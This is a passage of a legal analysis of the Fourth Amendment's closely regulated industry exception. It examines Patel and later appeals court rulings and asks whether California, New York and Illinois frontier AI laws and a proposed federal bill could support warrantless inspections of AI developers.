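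The majority said history was relevant, but the city's evidence of a "centuries-old tradition" was mostly about innkeepers' duties to the public. A Massachusetts law of 1786, for instance, required them to provide lodging for travellers and hay for their horses. Such duties did not oblige innkeepers to let officials search. Some hotels used to leave their registers open on the desk, but letting the public read a register does not give the government a right to demand it. Modern registers also contain driver's licence and credit card numbers, and the old ones had nothing equivalent.

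The distinction between regulation and inspection could matter to AI companies, which are subject to many general laws on consumer protection, privacy and employment. Under *Patel*, laws that apply to businesses of all kinds do very little to make an industry "closely regulated", however many there are.

### Scalia's dissent

Justice Scalia, joined by Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Thomas, thought the majority misunderstood the exception. He wrote that officials may search closely regulated businesses without a warrant because of what people entering such a trade expect, and that the reason has "nothing to do with" the risk of harm these businesses pose. He looked instead at how long the government had regulated the trade, how comprehensive the rules were and whether other places had similar ones.

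He had evidence on all of these. Massachusetts in 1788 let local officers called tithingmen search public houses every Sabbath without a warrant. Los Angeles and California regulated motels' taxes, prices, bedding and the washing of drinking glasses, and some of these rules came with their own inspection powers. Cities in at least 41 states had register laws like the one in Los Angeles. He also thought the count of four industries was misleading, because the Supreme Court chooses which cases it hears. Lower courts, which cannot choose their cases, had accepted pharmacies, nursing homes, day-care centres, commercial fishing, jewellers and rabbit dealers as closely regulated. Since 1970 the Supreme Court had rejected that label only once, in *Barlow's*.

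The majority has a fair answer to some of Scalia's points. A hundred copies of the same register law show that cities want to inspect registers, but if one such law cannot make hotels closely regulated, it is not obvious why a hundred can. Still, in *Burger* the Court had counted the junkyard inspection laws of nearly forty states in the government's favour. Sotomayor also did not mention the tithingmen, although they were Scalia's best evidence that officials had searched inns as well as regulated them.

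His comparison with junkyards is harder to answer. In *Burger*, the Court accepted registration, a record book and the display of a registration number as enough, and hotels were subject to all of these requirements and more. The majority did not explain why these were enough for junkyards but not for hotels. Landmark Legal Foundation (2026), a public-interest law firm that wants the Court to narrow the exception, quotes a 2016 *Harvard Law Review* note's criticism that *Patel* did not expressly distinguish *Burger* and even borrowed reasoning from the *Burger* dissent. That seems right. Brennan had objected that New York City imposed comparable requirements on bowling alleys and coffeehouses, and Sotomayor used much the same argument against Los Angeles. The only clear difference she gave between junkyards and hotels was the risk they posed.

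### Failing the Burger criteria as well

The majority added that the ordinance would have failed even if hotels had been closely regulated. It assumed that the city had a substantial interest in accurate registers, but held that the ordinance did not meet the other two *Burger* criteria.

On necessity, the city argued that an operator who could ask for a hearing would use the time to falsify the register. The Court replied that the government could make this argument about any record-keeping rule, and that it had already rejected the argument in *Barlow's*. Police could still get an *ex parte* warrant for a surprise inspection or guard the register until the hearing. The city had also offered no evidence that hotels would regularly refuse inspections.

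Scalia called the idea of guarding registers "equal parts *1984* and *Alice in Wonderland*", since it protected motels from inspection of their registers by letting police seize the registers. He added that police could not know in advance which of some 2,000 motels would refuse, so they would need a warrant for every visit. More seriously, he argued that the majority had introduced a least-restrictive-means test, under which a search is unnecessary whenever a less intrusive method exists. Because officials could also have obtained *ex parte* warrants for the liquor, gun, mine and junkyard inspections, he thought the Court had implicitly overruled all four cases.

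That goes too far, because the majority cited those cases as good law. But the two decisions are in tension, since the Court ignored Brennan's point about *ex parte* warrants in *Burger* and relied on the same point to strike down a law in *Patel*. One way to reconcile them is that stolen parts move through a yard within days, so inspectors need to visit often, whereas a register stays at the hotel. A government lawyer defending warrantless AI inspections would have to explain in similar detail why a warrant would not work. Scalia's point about the burden of getting warrants would be little help, since there are only a handful of frontier developers and a court could easily handle a warrant for each visit.

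The ordinance also lacked the "certainty and regularity" that makes a statute an adequate substitute for a warrant, because it did not sufficiently limit officers' discretion over which hotels to search and when. The Court contrasted it with the mine law, which required at least four inspections a year, and the junkyard law, which it said called for inspections on a "regular basis".

Scalia pointed out that ten searches a day are also "at least four times a year". A minimum does not stop harassment, and the laws the Court had upheld contained no maximum. He also noted that the ordinance covered one book kept in or next to a public reception area, while the earlier laws let inspectors into storerooms, mines and yards. He was right that the ordinance was narrower in what officers could see. But he had himself quoted *Barlow's* on the danger of leaving officials to decide "when to search and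 whom to search", and the ordinance did not limit either decision. Even without a cap, a required number of visits limits that discretion somewhat, because every mine gets inspected and an owner can tell a routine visit from an unusual one. The New York junkyard law upheld in *Burger*, however, did not really set a schedule either. After *Patel*, copying its looser clause into an AI statute would be a considerable risk.

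### Google's warning

Google, which an AI inspection law would now cover, filed an *amicus curiae* (friend-of-the-court) brief in January 2015 in support of the motels. It was concerned about its users' data. The government read the legal rule of the time to mean that people lost their privacy interest in information they gave to a business, and Los Angeles said that the hotel had little interest in it either. Google argued that if both were right, the government could order an email provider to collect identifying details about its customers and hand them over on demand, and nobody would be entitled to object.

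Google warned in its brief that if a "hodgepodge" of rules was enough to bring hotels under the exception, it might also be enough for internet and telecommunications services, which are broadly regulated too. The company argued that it was circular to count the inspection law as proof that an industry was closely regulated, and that criminals' use of anonymous services could no more justify warrantless searches of internet businesses than of motels. Sotomayor also used the word "hodgepodge", and she cited briefs from Google and the US Chamber of Commerce when she wrote that the city's approach would leave hardly any business outside the exception.

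Google's warning was partly self-interested, and Los Angeles had not asked for anything like access to email. But it was a reasonable reading of the city's theory, and it applies more directly to AI developers, whose logs can contain what customers typed as well as who they were. However, Google also said in its brief that the pattern of regulation was a more important feature of the four recognised industries than the potential danger to the public, which it conceded each of them posed. On that view, a sufficiently dense set of rules for frontier AI could bring Google itself under the exception.

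### Does an industry have to be dangerous?

Sotomayor did not say whether an industry must be inherently dangerous to be closely regulated, or whether danger is only one consideration. Early readers thought inherent danger was required. Little wrote that only "intrinsically dangerous" industries now seemed exempt from precompliance review. Milligan saw the decision as a small win for pharmacies, nursing homes and jewellery shops, which could demand such review unless a court found them inherently dangerous. The Buckeye Institute's *Amicus Brief in Johnson v Smith* (2023), an advocacy document, treats "a clear and significant risk to the public welfare" as the first part of a three-part *Patel* test.

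That reading has good support, because it is hard to explain without the risk why junkyards qualify and hotels do not. But the majority did not announce a new test. It discussed regulation and history at length, which would have been unnecessary if the lack of danger had settled the matter. It also left in place the statement in *Dewey* that the pervasiveness and regularity of regulation are decisive. Danger must also be a loose requirement if junkyards meet it, since the harm there came from thieves and the yard only gave them somewhere to sell. Most likely, the absence of any special risk counts heavily against the government, but the presence of one is not enough by itself to bring an industry within the exception.

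The Court also did not say that the list of four was closed. "Only four" describes what it had decided so far, and the majority neither approved nor disapproved the longer list that Scalia had taken from the lower courts. Those courts still apply the exception beyond the four. The Ninth Circuit (2025), for example, accepted that massage therapy, a trade already on Scalia's list, is closely regulated in Montana. According to Landmark, the Supreme Court had not revisited the test by April 2026. It had a possible opportunity in a case about Maine lobstermen, who must carry GPS trackers on their boats. The Pacific Legal Foundation's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), filed for one of them, mainly asks how the rules on trespass apply to such searches, but Landmark urged the Court to use the case to define a closely regulated industry. Maine chose not to respond, and in June the Court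 asked it to, according to the Supreme Court's docket for *Frank Thompson, Petitioner v. Carl Wilson* (2026).

The uncertainty about how to read *Patel* has a limited effect on frontier AI. The government could make a far better case for inherent risk than Los Angeles could for hotels, so a strict danger requirement might not hurt it much. But it would still need a comprehensive scheme of regulation aimed at the industry, and the technology's danger cannot substitute for one on either reading.

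## How courts now decide whether an industry is closely regulated

Federal appeals courts disagree about how much of the older law on closely regulated industries still applies after *Patel*. Each court's rulings bind the federal trial courts in its own group of states, so a business's chances depend partly on where it sues. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in California, which is covered by the Ninth Circuit, and that court reads *Patel* as changing very little.

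### Massage businesses in California

Phillip Killgore ran the Lavender Massage Center in South El Monte, in Los Angeles County. In July 2017 the city gave him a permit that set 16 conditions on matters such as hygiene, opening hours and advertising, and required him to allow two inspections a year. A month later, police began investigating the business for prostitution. An undercover officer said someone there had offered him sex, and officers searched the premises with a warrant. Killgore alleged that city officials then entered three times in February 2018, without his consent or a court order, and searched areas closed to the public. Nobody filed criminal charges, but the city eventually revoked his permit.

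Killgore sued, and the trial court dismissed the case. A three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in *Killgore v. City of South El Monte* (2021), in an opinion by Judge Owens. California certifies massage therapists, restricts what they may wear and which parts of the body they may massage, and can discipline an owner for what the staff do. The city had its own rules on lighting, ventilation and locked doors. Owens called the case "a textbook application" of the exception. He counted more than 30 years of regulation, since a California appeals court had held in 1985 that massage was closely regulated, and noted that the junkyard law in *Burger* was much newer and less thorough.

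Killgore argued that *Patel* ruled this out. Owens replied that hotels are a very different business, because the Supreme Court has repeatedly protected the privacy of hotel rooms, and that Killgore had cited nothing to suggest that *Patel* had "detonated" the earlier cases. The point about hotel rooms is weak because the decisions he cited protect guests in their rooms, whereas *Patel* concerned registers that the hotels kept at the front desk. His better argument was that California's massage rules were detailed and specific to the trade, while Los Angeles had relied mostly on general rules in *Patel*.

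Owens settled the industry's status without asking whether massage is dangerous. He mentioned prostitution and human trafficking only afterward, when he applied the *Burger* criteria, and there he was again generous to the city. He reasoned that a massage business could easily conceal violations such as unlicensed staff, but did not consider whether an *ex parte* warrant would have solved the problem. He also read the two inspections a year in Killgore's permit as a minimum, so the extra visits did not break any limit.

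### Dog kennels in Kansas

The Tenth Circuit, which covers Kansas, gave *Patel* more weight. Scott Johnson trains bird dogs at the homestead where he lives with his wife, Harlene Hoyt. Kansas requires a licence for this and treats accepting the licence as consent to routine inspections. Since 2018 the law has forbidden inspectors to give notice of them. An owner who refuses an inspection can lose the licence, and one who fails to make the premises available within 30 minutes of an inspector's arrival owes a $200 fee. The couple sued, and the trial court dismissed the case.

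Judge Hartz (2024), in *Johnson v. Smith*, revived their Fourth Amendment claim. From *Patel* he took the rule that a court must ignore the inspection clause when it decides whether an industry is closely regulated. He also concluded that danger counts, because people who do dangerous work can expect the government to watch them more closely. He then set out four factors:

- the history of warrantless inspections in the industry;
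- how extensive and intrusive its regulation is;
- whether other jurisdictions regulate it in a similar way;
- whether it would threaten the public welfare if nobody regulated it.

The list comes from *Zadeh v. Robinson* (2019), in which the Fifth Circuit refused to treat the medical profession as closely regulated. Wheely, a car service suing New York City, cites the case in its *Brief for Plaintiffs-Appellants* (2026) because the court ruled this way even though it accepted that medicine was "extensively regulated". The list adds the *Patel* majority's concern with danger to the factors in Justice Scalia's dissent, which makes it close to a compromise between the two.

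Hartz still had to decide which industry he was judging. Kansas argued that all businesses housing animals were one industry. Johnson said that his trade was training hunting dogs, and that his customers already watched over their own dogs. Hartz settled on boarding and training kennels, which Kansas licenses separately and many other states do not regulate. He relied in part on a 2023 Fifth Circuit case about a rule requiring charter boats to transmit their location to the government. The trial court had upheld the rule because fishing in general was closely regulated, but the Fifth Circuit reversed because charter boats were a small and different part of fishing.

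A business cannot always avoid closely regulated status by describing itself narrowly. Hartz also cited a rancher who drove his own dump truck and said he was not really in the trucking business. The Eighth Circuit ruled against him in 2019 because his truck was still subject to many of the trucking rules and could still damage roads and endanger other drivers. Still, how a court defines the industry can matter a great deal. A year after the Fifth Circuit refused the status to medicine as a whole, it assumed that pain management clinics had it, according to Owens.

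Defining the industry narrowly would help the government because frontier AI development is easier to present as dangerous than software in general, and a law aimed at it would be specific to the trade. But the government could not then rely on the longer regulatory history of telecommunications or computing unless a court accepted, as in *Burger*, that the new trade was a branch of an older one.

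With the industry defined, Hartz went through the factors. Kansas's detailed rules on housing, cleaning, feeding, exercise and veterinary care helped the state because they applied to a limited group of businesses, but he did not think that detail was enough. He asked whether an owner who knew the rules would clearly expect unannounced inspections, and he looked at other states' laws. By his count, 34 states had laws aimed at pet businesses and 20 regulated boarding or training kennels. Only nine allowed unannounced, warrantless inspections of them beyond the first licensing visit or a complaint, while the comparable count in *Burger* was 38.

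Kansas had allowed warrantless inspections of boarding kennels since 1991, and Hartz gave those 33 years no particular weight. Owens had treated a slightly longer period, counted from the 1985 ruling, as a real history of regulation for massage. Neither judge explained how long a history must be. They differed partly because Hartz compared the kennel law with the 140 years of junk-shop inspections described in *Burger*, while Owens compared the massage rules with the recent car-dismantling law that the Court upheld in that case.

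*Johnson* leaves open whether kennels fall within the exception. The trial court had dismissed the case before anyone gathered evidence, so the appeals court had to take Johnson's account as true, including his claim that training dogs is not dangerous. Hartz sent the case back and said that the evidence might yet favour Kansas. If it does, the state must also meet the *Burger* criteria, for which he set a higher standard than the Ninth Circuit had. Kansas needs factual support for the claim that supervising these particular kennels would protect animals, and evidence from practice that it cannot enforce its rules without surprise warrantless inspections.

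Hartz's opinion read the remark about nuclear power in *Dewey* to mean that a new industry posing a substantial new threat could be closely regulated even with no history of regulation. That reading would be very useful to a government defending AI inspections. It was not necessary to his decision, since nobody thought kennels were new or especially dangerous, but it shows that a court that takes danger seriously may count it in the government's favor as well as against it.

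### Wheely and New York City's trip records

The most recent dispute involves Wheely, a London-based technology company whose app lets passengers book chauffeured cars and which advertises its respect for their privacy. According to *Wheely v. City of New York* (Bondank-Harmon and Cavedon, 2026), a summary of the Cato Institute's brief supporting the company, Wheely left Russia when the government there demanded access to passengers' location data. It began operating in New York City in March 2026. The city's Taxi and Limousine Commission requires every company that dispatches for-hire cars to send it monthly records of every trip.

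The record identifies the driver and the car and gives the time and place of each pickup and drop-off. Companies may report places as street addresses or as coordinates to five decimal places, which locate a passenger to within about three feet. The record omits passengers' names, but Wheely says an outsider can easily identify many of them. Wheely also says the commission has received nearly 8,000 public-records requests for location data since 2015 and released at least some data in response to each. A company that files late or incomplete records can be fined $100 to $500 per violation and have its licence suspended.

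The commission began collecting pickup records in 2014 and added drop-offs in 2017, mainly to identify drivers who worked dangerously long hours. *New York City Says Uber Must Share Ride Data* (Morris, 2017) reported that Uber campaigned against the 2017 rule on privacy grounds. Nobody challenged the current rules as unconstitutional until Wheely sued in February 2026. Judge Colleen McMahon of the federal trial court for southern New York rejected the challenge on April 10, according to Bloomberg Law's *NYC Defeats Privacy Challenge to Ride-Share Trip-Reporting Rules* (2026). She agreed that Wheely had an interest in keeping trip data confidential, but held that the for-hire car business is closely regulated.

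*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Wheely, quotes much of her reasoning. She found that the commission regulates almost every aspect of the business, including who owns it, what contracts it makes with drivers and the condition of its cars. She also considered the business risky because passengers, often alone and late at night, trust their safety to drivers they do not know. On history, she noted that companies had been reporting trips since at least 2015 and that the major ones had complied.

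The first of these reasons is the strongest, because the rules on vehicle inspections and contracts with drivers are specific to the trade, and Los Angeles could point to few such rules for hotels. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce is right that some of the other rules she listed are common, since New York also fingerprints people who service burglar alarms and regulates how every employer pays its staff.

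Her finding of danger is harder to defend after *Patel*. As Wheely points out, hotel guests also trust strangers with their safety, including while they sleep. The company's figures suggest that the risk is small, with the city's for-hire drivers receiving 0.68 complaints per 100,000 trips in 2025. The commission had also conceded in 2017 that almost none of its drivers worked excessive hours. If a general worry about trusting strangers were enough, almost every service business would satisfy the danger factor.

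McMahon also gave a separate reason that would apply to any industry. New York law lets a business challenge an agency in state court under Article 78, and she held that this gave Wheely its chance for precompliance review. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects that this is circular, because the rule demands every record automatically and Wheely can challenge only the rule itself. If the chance to bring that challenge made the rule lawful, every such challenge would fail. The objection seems correct, because Wheely never receives a particular demand that a neutral official could review.

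Wheely appealed to the Second Circuit. One of the court's judges briefly suspended the rules in April, but on May 28 a panel refused to block them for the rest of the appeal, citing the very high standard for such orders. That refusal does not indicate how the court will rule. The appeal was still pending in early August 2026 (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026). *Privacy 'an asymmetrical risk' for the rich* (Giannotti, 2026) reported that Wheely's chief executive was prepared to go to the Supreme Court.

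A judge in the same federal trial court blocked another of the city's data demands, a law that required home-sharing platforms such as Airbnb to report their hosts' names, contact details and rental histories, according to *Federal Court* (2019), a post by the privacy advocacy group EPIC.

### What the courts look for

These cases turn on much the same considerations, which the table sets out for each trade.

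| Trade and court | In favour of the status | Against it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical practice (Fifth Circuit, 2019) | Extensive regulation | Regulation was not enough by itself | Status refused |
| Massage (Ninth Circuit, 2021) | Detailed rules for the trade; permits the city could revoke; over 30 years of regulation | No finding of danger | Government won |
| Boarding and training kennels (Tenth Circuit, 2024) | Detailed rules for the trade; licences and penalties | No long history; few similar inspections elsewhere; no evidence of danger | Owner's claim revived |
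| For-hire cars (New York trial court, 2026) | Rules on most of the business; licences and fines; some risk to passengers | Trip reporting only about a decade old | City won; appeal pending in August 2026 |

Rules specific to the trade matter most, and no court in these cases granted closely regulated status without them. Licensing and penalties also help the government because they show that it can shut down a business that breaks the rules. They are not decisive, though, since Kansas had both for kennels.

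**Notice** underlies the other questions because the exception depends on what an owner expects. Courts disagree about what gives notice. Owens thought that numerous, specific rules should have warned Killgore that inspectors would come, while Hartz wanted rules that pointed to unannounced inspections in particular. When the Third Circuit refused in 2016 to treat producers of pornography as closely regulated, it doubted that the government could lower an industry's expectation of privacy simply by ordering inspections, especially in an industry that existed before the law.

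**History and practice elsewhere** are less predictable factors. More than 30 years of regulation helped the government in California but did little for it in Kansas. New York won even though its own commission had boasted that its trip data were "unmatched by any other jurisdiction". Under the Tenth Circuit's approach, the government's position would be weak if only one state inspected AI developers, and much stronger under a federal law or similar laws in most states.

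The appeals courts disagree most openly about **danger**. According to Hartz, the Fifth, Sixth and Seventh Circuits treat it as one factor, while the Eighth seems to require it. The difference has not mattered much so far, because the government won the dump-truck case in which the Eighth Circuit used its stricter wording. Courts are more willing to find danger when a legislature has documented it. In 2016 the Seventh Circuit accepted commercial trucking as closely regulated partly because Congress had recorded in 1935 that companies were making drivers work 18 to 20 hours a day. If Congress wanted to bring frontier AI under the exception, it would therefore help to hold hearings and write specific findings into the law.

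### Have courts stretched the exception?

Business groups and civil liberties organisations argue for a narrow exception. The Pacific Legal Foundation, the Buckeye Institute and the New Civil Liberties Alliance filed briefs for Johnson. In Wheely's case, the New Civil Liberties Alliance's *NCLA Tells Second Circuit* says that the Supreme Court requires an industry to be both intrinsically dangerous and pervasively regulated. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce goes further on history, arguing that the exception requires something like hundreds of years of close control, with guns as a rare departure from that rule.

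Neither version fits the precedents well. Under *Dewey*, the deciding factor is how pervasive and regular the regulation is, and *Patel* did not change that. The courts that still add industries to the list rely on this older test. When the Sixth Circuit added dealers in precious metals in 2018, it said that *Patel* had clarified *Burger* but that the plaintiffs read it too narrowly. According to Wheely, McMahon cited Scalia's dissent for the idea that many more than four businesses qualify. Wheely objects that she should have followed the majority, but the majority had left the list open.

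The critics are right that the exception has grown, though most of the growth came before *Patel*. Owens listed seven industries that the Ninth Circuit had accepted as closely regulated between 1980 and 2008, including family day care, veterinary drugs and foreign trade zones. Since *Patel*, the appeals courts have also accepted strip clubs and trucking but rejected medicine, pornography and charter boats, so the results are more mixed than either side suggests.

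The strongest objection to the test is that each new rule lowers a business's expectation of privacy and so makes the next intrusion easier to justify, which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce calls a "death spiral." The Chamber also complains that McMahon counted the silence of existing companies against a newcomer, which in effect sets a deadline for challenging a rule that can pass before later entrants exist. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google accepted an inspection law without challenging it, a court following McMahon could treat their acceptance as evidence against a start-up that objected years later.

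The Tenth Circuit disregards the inspection clause and considers whether the remaining rules would lead an owner to expect inspectors. This answers part of the objection, but a legislature can still write many other rules first. In that case, the *Burger* criteria do more to protect businesses. The Sixth Circuit accepted that precious-metal dealers were closely regulated but still struck down Ohio's warrantless inspections of all their books and records, because the state's chief examiner had testified that only one dealer in three years had refused to show them.

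## Do today's AI laws make frontier development closely regulated?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law aimed at frontier AI developers. None of the three lets an official enter a developer's premises or examine its models, so a surprise inspection that relied on them would fail for lack of statutory authority. The laws would still matter if a legislature later authorised inspections, because a court judging that statute would consider how heavily governments already regulated the industry.

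### What the three states require

California's law came first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The other two states copied most of its structure and definitions.

California's *SB 53* (2025) covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. It puts heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The law firm Akerman estimates that the same thresholds in Illinois cover perhaps a dozen companies.

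A large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The statute defines that risk narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

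Every frontier developer must also publish a short report with each new model, and large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents", such as a theft of model weights that leads to someone's death.

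The office reviews these reports, but the statute gives it no power to visit a developer, question its staff or demand its files. A developer may redact trade secrets from what it publishes and must keep the unredacted version for five years. The statute doesn't let officials demand that version, so the state's Attorney General, who can sue large developers for breaches, would have to get it through ordinary legal process such as a subpoena. California relies instead on insiders, by barring developers from retaliating against safety staff who report a serious danger to the Attorney General.

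New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in December 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 that rewrote it to resemble California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended act, *Senate Bill 8828* (New York State Senate, 2026), creates an office within the Department of Financial Services to administer it. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a statement naming its offices, main owners and contacts, and has paid its share of the office's costs.

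The office can also write rules. The act gives extra reporting and publication duties as examples, including information about what happened after an incident, but does not mention inspections. The department examines banks and insurers under other statutes, which do not cover AI developers. New York's rules could therefore become much more detailed without a new vote in the legislature, but the office could not use them to give itself a right of entry.

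Illinois went furthest with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed in July 2026. It is the first law to require independent safety audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The bill passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, with support from OpenAI and Anthropic. Akerman thinks California and New York still lack a clear way to verify that a developer follows its own framework, a gap the Illinois law's audits are meant to fill.

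The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an outside firm every year to check whether it complies. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted documents, but the developer may make the auditor read them on site and forbid copying or note-taking. The developer then publishes a redacted copy of the audit report and sends the same copy to the state.

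| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Registration | None | Statement every two years, plus a share of costs | Statement every year, plus a share of costs |
| Deadline to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
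| Who checks compliance | Nobody routinely | The new state office, from filings | A private auditor, yearly |
| Official entry or examination of models | None | None | None |

In all three states, these fines apply only to large developers. A smaller company that trained a frontier model would have to report a critical safety incident but would face no fine under these clauses for failing to do so.

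### How the laws measure up

A government lawyer could use these laws to argue that frontier development is closely regulated. They apply only to frontier developers, unlike the business licences and taxes that Los Angeles relied on in *Patel*. The California Legislature also found that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks through hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, and New York made a similar but more general finding. Courts have given weight to such findings in other industries, and there were no comparable findings about hotels.

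The rest of the case for close regulation is weak. Courts look for rules that govern how a business operates, but these laws mostly require a developer to describe how it has chosen to operate. The developer writes its own framework and can change it as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. The state can fine a company for breaking its framework, but no official sets the safety standard in it. The mine operators in *Dewey*, by contrast, had to follow detailed federal standards that they could not change.

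None of the states licenses developers. New York bars a company from operating without a current statement, but the codified rule, the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), gives the office no grounds for refusing or revoking one. The specific penalty for operating without a statement is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid costs. For the smallest company the rule covers, a year of the daily penalty is less than 0.1% of annual revenue. By contrast, massage businesses in California and kennels in Kansas could lose the right to operate.

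*Dewey* requires a law to give notice of periodic inspections, and the lack of that notice is the biggest gap in the three AI laws. Someone who read all three would expect to write reports and, in Illinois, to pay an auditor, but would have no reason to expect government inspections. The redaction rules also weigh against treating developers as closely regulated, because a developer in Illinois may withhold its trade secrets from the state as well as from the public. It would be odd to treat that developer as having given up its privacy against the same state.

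History matters less, since the Court said in *Dewey* that a new industry could qualify as closely regulated. Still, California's law has been in force for only eleven months, and the other two states' laws do not yet apply. In a case about kennels, the Tenth Circuit thought nine states with surprise inspections were too few to help Kansas's case much. None of the three states that regulate frontier AI provides for surprise inspections.

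The government's best precedent would be *Burger*, where registration, a fee and record-keeping were enough to make a business closely regulated. A large AI developer in New York will have to register, pay a fee, publish its safety procedures and report incidents, and it will face fines of up to $3 million for violations. The hotels in *Patel* had comparable duties and still fell outside the exception, but frontier AI poses a far clearer risk than hotels do.

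That argument could persuade a court that followed *Burger* literally, and it means a legislature would have something to build on. It would probably fail today, even in the Ninth Circuit, which has been generous to governments. The massage businesses there had been subject to decades of rules on staff, premises and conduct, and a year of disclosure duties is far less regulation than that.

### New York's own constitution

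In New York the *Burger* argument would not help the state, because New York's highest court has read the state constitution to protect people more than the Fourth Amendment does. In *People v. Scott* (1992), it held that the same junkyard clause the U.S. Supreme Court had upheld five years earlier violated the state constitution's ban on unreasonable searches. That ruling came in a vehicle dismantler's case, which the court decided together with Scott's own case about a search of private land.

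The New York judges agreed in substance with Justice Brennan. They thought the regulation of dismantlers was too light to count as pervasive, and they objected that the law let officers choose which yards to search and how often. In their view, the inspections served mainly to find evidence of crime, even though they were part of a regulatory scheme.

A state office that wanted to inspect AI developers in New York would have to satisfy the state court's decision in *Scott* as well as the Fourth Amendment. The filing and reporting duties in the RAISE Act resemble the registration and record-keeping that the court found inadequate, so the legislature would have to add much more before warrantless inspections could begin. The court also objected to detectives using inspections to look for stolen cars. An AI inspector from the Department of Financial Services would at least avoid that objection,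 as a civil regulator checking safety procedures. The U.S. Supreme Court could not overrule the state court's reading of the New York constitution, because state courts have final authority over the meaning of their own constitutions.

*Scott* does not bind federal inspectors, even in New York. A federal inspection law would have to meet only the more permissive federal test, as would state inspection laws in states whose courts follow *Burger*.

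### When a private auditor does the looking

The Fourth Amendment restrains the government, so a private firm's review of a company's files is a "search" under the amendment only if the firm acts as the government's agent. It therefore matters whether Illinois made auditors its agents by requiring audits.

The leading case is *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989). Federal rules required railways to test their crews' blood and urine after serious accidents, and allowed them to test in some other situations. The railways were private employers, but the Supreme Court treated both kinds of test as government searches. It did so for the required tests because the law compelled them, and for the optional tests because the government had overridden conflicting state laws and union contracts, claimed a right to receive results, and left workers no real freedom to refuse. The Court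 then upheld the warrantless tests, partly because railway workers worked in an industry already heavily regulated for safety.

Judged only by how much the state compels, Illinois's audits look like searches. The state orders them, requires the developer to open its files and can fine it up to $1 million for a first failure to hire an auditor. But the railways in *Skinner* were searching other people, who had no say in who tested them or how. In Illinois, the company being examined picks the examiner, signs the contract, decides where the documents stay and removes its secrets from the report before the state sees it. Akerman loosely compares SB 315 with federal securities law, which has long required public companies to hire independent accountants to audit their books. Courts have not generally treated those audits as government searches.

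An Illinois audit is probably not a search by the state, although *Skinner* leaves room for a developer to argue otherwise. The answer would change if the state chose the auditor, directed the work or took the auditor's notes. The act exempts auditors' working papers from public records requests if they "come into the possession" of officials, but it gives officials no power to demand the papers. Akerman does not include a Fourth Amendment claim among the three most likely constitutional challenges to the law, which it lists as compelled speech, vagueness and the burden on interstate commerce.

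The audits also do little to make frontier AI closely regulated. Developers know that outsiders will review their compliance every year, and a court could count that in favour of a later inspection law. But they have been told to expect a contractor bound by confidentiality, not a government inspector. The trade groups that opposed the bill also complained that the state had no settled standards for the auditors to apply, and rules that vague are poor evidence of close regulation.

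### The bills in Congress

Congress has not passed a law specifically regulating frontier developers. The most developed proposal came from Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA). In June 2026 they circulated a discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), whose first title deals with frontier AI. In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which turns one part of that draft into a bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists four other sponsors from both parties and a referral to two House committees on July 23, with no further action as of September.

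The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers to register and undergo a yearly private audit much like the one in Illinois. "Very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also have to retain an "independent verification organization", a private body licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The verifier would judge whether the developer's precautions were adequate, not only whether the developer had kept its own promises.

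These verifiers come much closer to government inspectors. A very large developer would have to give them timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems. They would report to the company and the Under Secretary simultaneously at least every six months, and the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time. A verifier that thought a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development or use. Officials could also ask for the unredacted report and the material behind it.

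A court applying *Skinner* could well decide that such a verifier acts for the government, even though the developer hires it. The bill would then have a problem under *Patel*, because a developer that refused a verifier's request could be fined up to $1 million a day without first getting a hearing to contest the request. The developer would get a court hearing only when the Attorney General sued to collect. The omission would be easy to repair, since the bill already provides a hearing within weeks for a company challenging an order that suspends its model.

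Demands from officials themselves are easier to defend constitutionally, perhaps by accident. The bill does not list the duty to hand over the unredacted report on request among those that carry the daily fine. The Attorney General would therefore have to ask a court for an order, and the developer could object there before facing any penalty. The Court approved a similar procedure in *Dewey*.

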